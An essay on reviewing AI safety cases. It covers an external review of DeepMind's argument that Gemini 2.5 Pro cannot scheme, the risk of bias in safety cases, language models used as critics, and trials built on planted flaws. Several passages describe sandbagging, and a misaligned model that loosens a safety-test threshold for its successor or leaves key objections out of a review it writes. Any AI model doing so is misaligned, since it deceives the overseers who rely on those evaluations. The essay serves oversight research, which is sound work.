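DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. To do so, DeepMind reasoned, a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and situational awareness (an understanding of what it is and its circumstances). According to DeepMind's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

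*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six outsiders reviewed the safety case. Each worked about one day a week for three months, which together came to roughly four months of one person's time. DeepMind clarified its main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft, but the reviewers otherwise relied on public documents. They first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts, then used a structured method called Assurance 2.0.

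| Stage | Main findings |
|---|---|
| Independent reading | The case was incomplete, and many of the later concerns were already visible |
| Purpose and scope | DeepMind did not define "severe harm" or make clear whether the case had informed a release; "internal deployment" could mean DeepMind or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees |
| Description of the system | The reviewers listed 11 components, including memory, tools and human overseers; DeepMind's tests covered only the language model |
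| Routes to harm | A model could weaken safety systems that a later model then exploits |
| Logic and sources | DeepMind had not established that severe harm requires exceptional stealth |
| Weight of the evidence | Moderate support for narrow claims about the tests, weak support for claims about real use |
| Counter-cases | Three arguments that DeepMind relied too heavily on its tests, on human oversight, and on checking the product without checking the organisation |

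The dispute about stealth shows how a reviewer can challenge a single claim. DeepMind argued that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers found that DeepMind supported this claim with only a short paragraph of assertion, and they offered two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out over four million orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

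Knight Capital is a weaker example than CrowdStrike because its loss falls well short of the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. DeepMind hadn't defined severe harm, so the reviewers set the threshold themselves at $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. Both cases were accidents, so they don't show that a saboteur would have escaped notice. But the CrowdStrike update shows that one approved change can do enormous damage before anybody reacts, in which case stealth hardly matters. DeepMind's claim might hold if it covered only people and models that can't send changes to millions of machines.

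To weigh the test results, two reviewers asked how much more likely the results would be if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. They gave no numbers because they thought any would be too subjective. An invented example shows why sandbagging, or failing on purpose, bothered them. Suppose that a model without dangerous stealth abilities fails a set of stealth tests 95% of the time, and a model with them fails 5% of the time. If the two kinds of model were equally likely beforehand, a failure makes it 95% likely that the model lacks the abilities. If 30% of the capable models sandbag, that probability drops to 74%, and no number of further tests of the same kind can raise it above 77%.

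The two reviewers found the exercise valuable because it made them look at the evidence from several angles, but wrote that its outputs "were not directly useful". Companies that adopt score sheets may likewise find that filling them in helps more than the resulting numbers do.

### What the review says about structure and experience

The review's first stage gives some support to defenders of experienced judgement. Before any structured analysis, the team's pooled notes contained many of the concerns that the reviewers later developed. Members who knew more about AI, testing and safety engineering spotted problems more readily. But the notes were valuable in combination, and the members had written them separately, as advocates of structured procedures recommend.

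The structured work turned vague doubts into arguments that DeepMind could answer, but when the team reread its first notes at the end, it found four significant points it had not developed. For example, DeepMind's case covered whether the model was able to scheme but not whether it was inclined to, and it treated the ability as all or nothing. The reviewers thought they might have pursued these points if they had had more time. Any panel that uses a structured method should keep its members' first notes and reread them before it decides.

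The design can't show how much the structure added. The reviewers had studied the structured method the week before their first reading, so their first reading wasn't really unstructured. The same people then carried out the second stage with several more weeks to think. A fair comparison would need another team that spent as long reading and talking without the structured method. One member of the review team, Robin Bloomfield, also helped create Assurance 2.0, so he was partly judging his own method.

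There was also no list of the safety case's real flaws to check the reviewers' objections against. DeepMind did leave "severe harm" undefined, which is easy to verify, but nobody knows which of the other objections pointed to a real danger. The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's bias toward finding it safe, so they would probably have found plenty to say about a sound safety case too. They held the document to the standard of a deployment decision without knowing whether DeepMind had used it for one.

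Three months is also a long time when the case was meant to last only four months. The team suggests that a reviewer in close contact with the developer could send a case back as soon as they find that basic information is missing. Many of the scope problems would have justified sending this case back within days.

### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has long objected that people who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. The loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft supports her objection. The aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry concluded that the aircraft's safety case had missed the main dangers, largely because the people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway.

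Feakins and colleagues report a related worry from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risks, from the first design decisions until the system is retired. They think his criticism is aimed at "paper safety", where a company writes the document at the end to justify what it has already decided, and they say much current work on AI safety cases is drifting that way. They argue that aircraft engines are safe because of choices engineers make throughout development, and that testing the finished engine is only one step.

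This reply is right about good practice but doesn't fully answer Greenblatt. A company with a launch date is likely to write the document late, and if most companies do it badly, the practice should be judged by how it works when done badly.

A better defence is that the bias exists with or without the document. A team that believes in its model will also choose flattering results for an ordinary report, and outsiders will find it harder to see which assumption that report's conclusion depends on. For example, Barrett and colleagues could attack DeepMind's claim about human oversight because DeepMind had stated it.

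Reviewers can also follow Leveson's advice and try to prove the system unsafe, as Barrett and colleagues did in their three counter-cases against DeepMind's argument. Some AI researchers want developers to prepare "risk cases", which argue that a system is dangerous, alongside their safety cases. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. That history is a reason for caution, but an independent reviewer could still write a counter-case, and would have less reason than the developer to make it weak.

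### Language models as critics

A company could give the critic's job to a language model, which can read a long file in minutes and, unlike an employee, doesn't risk its career by disagreeing with executives. Researchers have tested this in several experiments on group decisions, with mixed results.

In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) had 138 three-person groups choose the best of three job candidates in an online chat. The task was a hidden profile, so members had to pool their private facts to find the right answer. In two-thirds of the groups, a language model followed the discussion and could summarise it, prompt a quiet member, or play devil's advocate when the group seemed to be agreeing too fast. The model was not told which candidate was best.

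All three members chose the right candidate in 15 of the 46 groups that had no help (33%). They did so in 26 of 46 (57%) when the model wrote to the whole group, and in the same number when it wrote to each member privately. This is a large gain for a cheap tool, but the experiment can't show how much of it came from the devil's advocate. The measure also required unanimity, and groups with a model were more likely to agree on a candidate, right or wrong. So part of the gain may have come from persuading the third member in groups where two already had the right answer.

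An earlier and larger experiment, *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, had a less favourable result. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 281 groups of five to choose a host city for a sporting event. Some groups had a language model that drew out quiet members and kept track of pros and cons. Others had a human facilitator doing the same job, a single written reminder to share information, or no help. The model got people to share more information, but neither it nor the human facilitator had a significant effect on the final choice.

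The experiments used different models, and only the later experiment included a devil's advocate. In the hiring task, members' own facts pointed to different candidates, which gave the groups something to argue about, whereas in the city task everyone's facts favoured the same wrong city. A panel reading a misleading safety file is closer to the city task, where the model did not improve decisions.

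A language model may still help a reviewer who already has doubts. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, a 2025 paper on a language-model devil's advocate, a junior group member said the model made it feel as though "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". Another wondered whether it was worth the effort if the outcome stayed the same. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites an experiment in which such a critic could improve groups' risk predictions under the right conditions, and suggests that AI may not share the difficulty human devil's advocates have in arguing for something they don't believe. But Nemeth objected mainly that listeners discount an argument when they know nobody believes it. They may discount a machine's argument for the same reason.

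Shared errors are a more serious problem. Running three copies of one model adds little if they all miss the same flaws, and models from different developers probably miss some of the same flaws too, because their training data overlap. A model can also pass its errors on to people. If all five reviewers start by reading its list of objections, they may all look for the problems on that list and overlook others, so they should write their own lists first.

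The risk is greatest when a company uses a model to review evidence about that same model or its successor. Barrett and colleagues describe how a misaligned model that helps to write a company's software could loosen the pass mark in a safety test so that a more dangerous successor passes. A model with the same aims could leave the most important objection out of its review. The company can still use the objections the model does raise, because people can check them, but it shouldn't treat a short list as a sign of safety. Using another developer's model as the critic would reduce this risk. To avoid sending a confidential file to a competitor, the company could run a model with downloadable weights on its own computers.

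### How to test a review procedure

Companies could find out which of these procedures work, though not by waiting for disasters. To compare two procedures, the number of decisions needed under each one is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here, p₁ and p₂ are the rates of some result under the two procedures. The constant 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size and a 5% risk of reporting a difference when none exists. If a new procedure cut harmful approvals from 2% of decisions to 1%, researchers would need about 2,300 decisions under each procedure, or 4,600 in total, to detect the drop. A company that made 20 such decisions a year would need about 230 years to make that many.

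Planted flaws make the problem manageable. If the bias-countering procedure raised the share of flaws that panels find from 50% to 65%, researchers would need only about 170 reviews of flawed files under each procedure to detect the improvement. Several companies, or an outside institute with access to their old files, could run the trial as follows.

1. Specialists who will not sit on the panels collect old release files and correct any known problems. They then make a flawed copy of each file. They might delete a failed test, substitute results from an earlier version of the model, or claim that the monitoring covers a tool it doesn't cover.
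2. The organisers randomly assign panels to free discussion or to the new procedure. Every panel gets a mixture of flawed and sound files, never both copies of the same one, and all panels have the same amount of time.
3. Members record their own risk estimates before and after the discussion. The panel then approves or holds the release and gives its reasons.
4. Judges who don't know which procedure a panel used decide whether its reasons identify the planted flaw. They also check unexpected objections, since a panel may have found a real problem in a "sound" file.

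Without the files that are sound, the trial could not distinguish better judgement from greater caution, as the two-panel example showed. The trial might, for example, compare free discussion with two new procedures and produce these results.

| | Flawed files stopped | Sound files stopped | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 50% | 20% | 0.84 |
| Procedure X | 65% | 20% | 1.23 |
| Procedure Y | 65% | 32% | 0.85 |

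Y has only made the panels stricter, but without the sound files it would look as good as X. The trial would need a little over 200 reviews of sound files under each procedure to detect Y's rise in needless holds from 20% to 32%.

The study would need even more reviews if each panel reviewed several files, because a good panel tends to do well on all of them. If each panel reviewed five flawed files and its results had a correlation of 0.1, the study would need about 240 reviews instead of 170. One company could run a smaller pilot, but with ten flawed files under each procedure, it could reliably detect only a very large improvement, such as a rise from 40% to 90%. It would be more useful for checking whether the flaws are too easy to find and whether the panels follow the procedure.

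The trial should also include some files in which every test result looks good but the model is hiding an ability. The organisers would release further evidence, such as records of the model's ordinary use, only if a panel asked for it. This would show whether a procedure leads people to question the evidence as well as discuss it.

Planted flaws are a limited test because specialists can plant only the kinds they have thought of. Panels in a trial also expect to find something wrong, and no launch depends on their answer. Airports deal with a similar problem by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-rays that security staff check during ordinary shifts. An AI company could occasionally plant a flaw in a real review file, with the board's permission, as long as somebody revealed it before the decision took effect.
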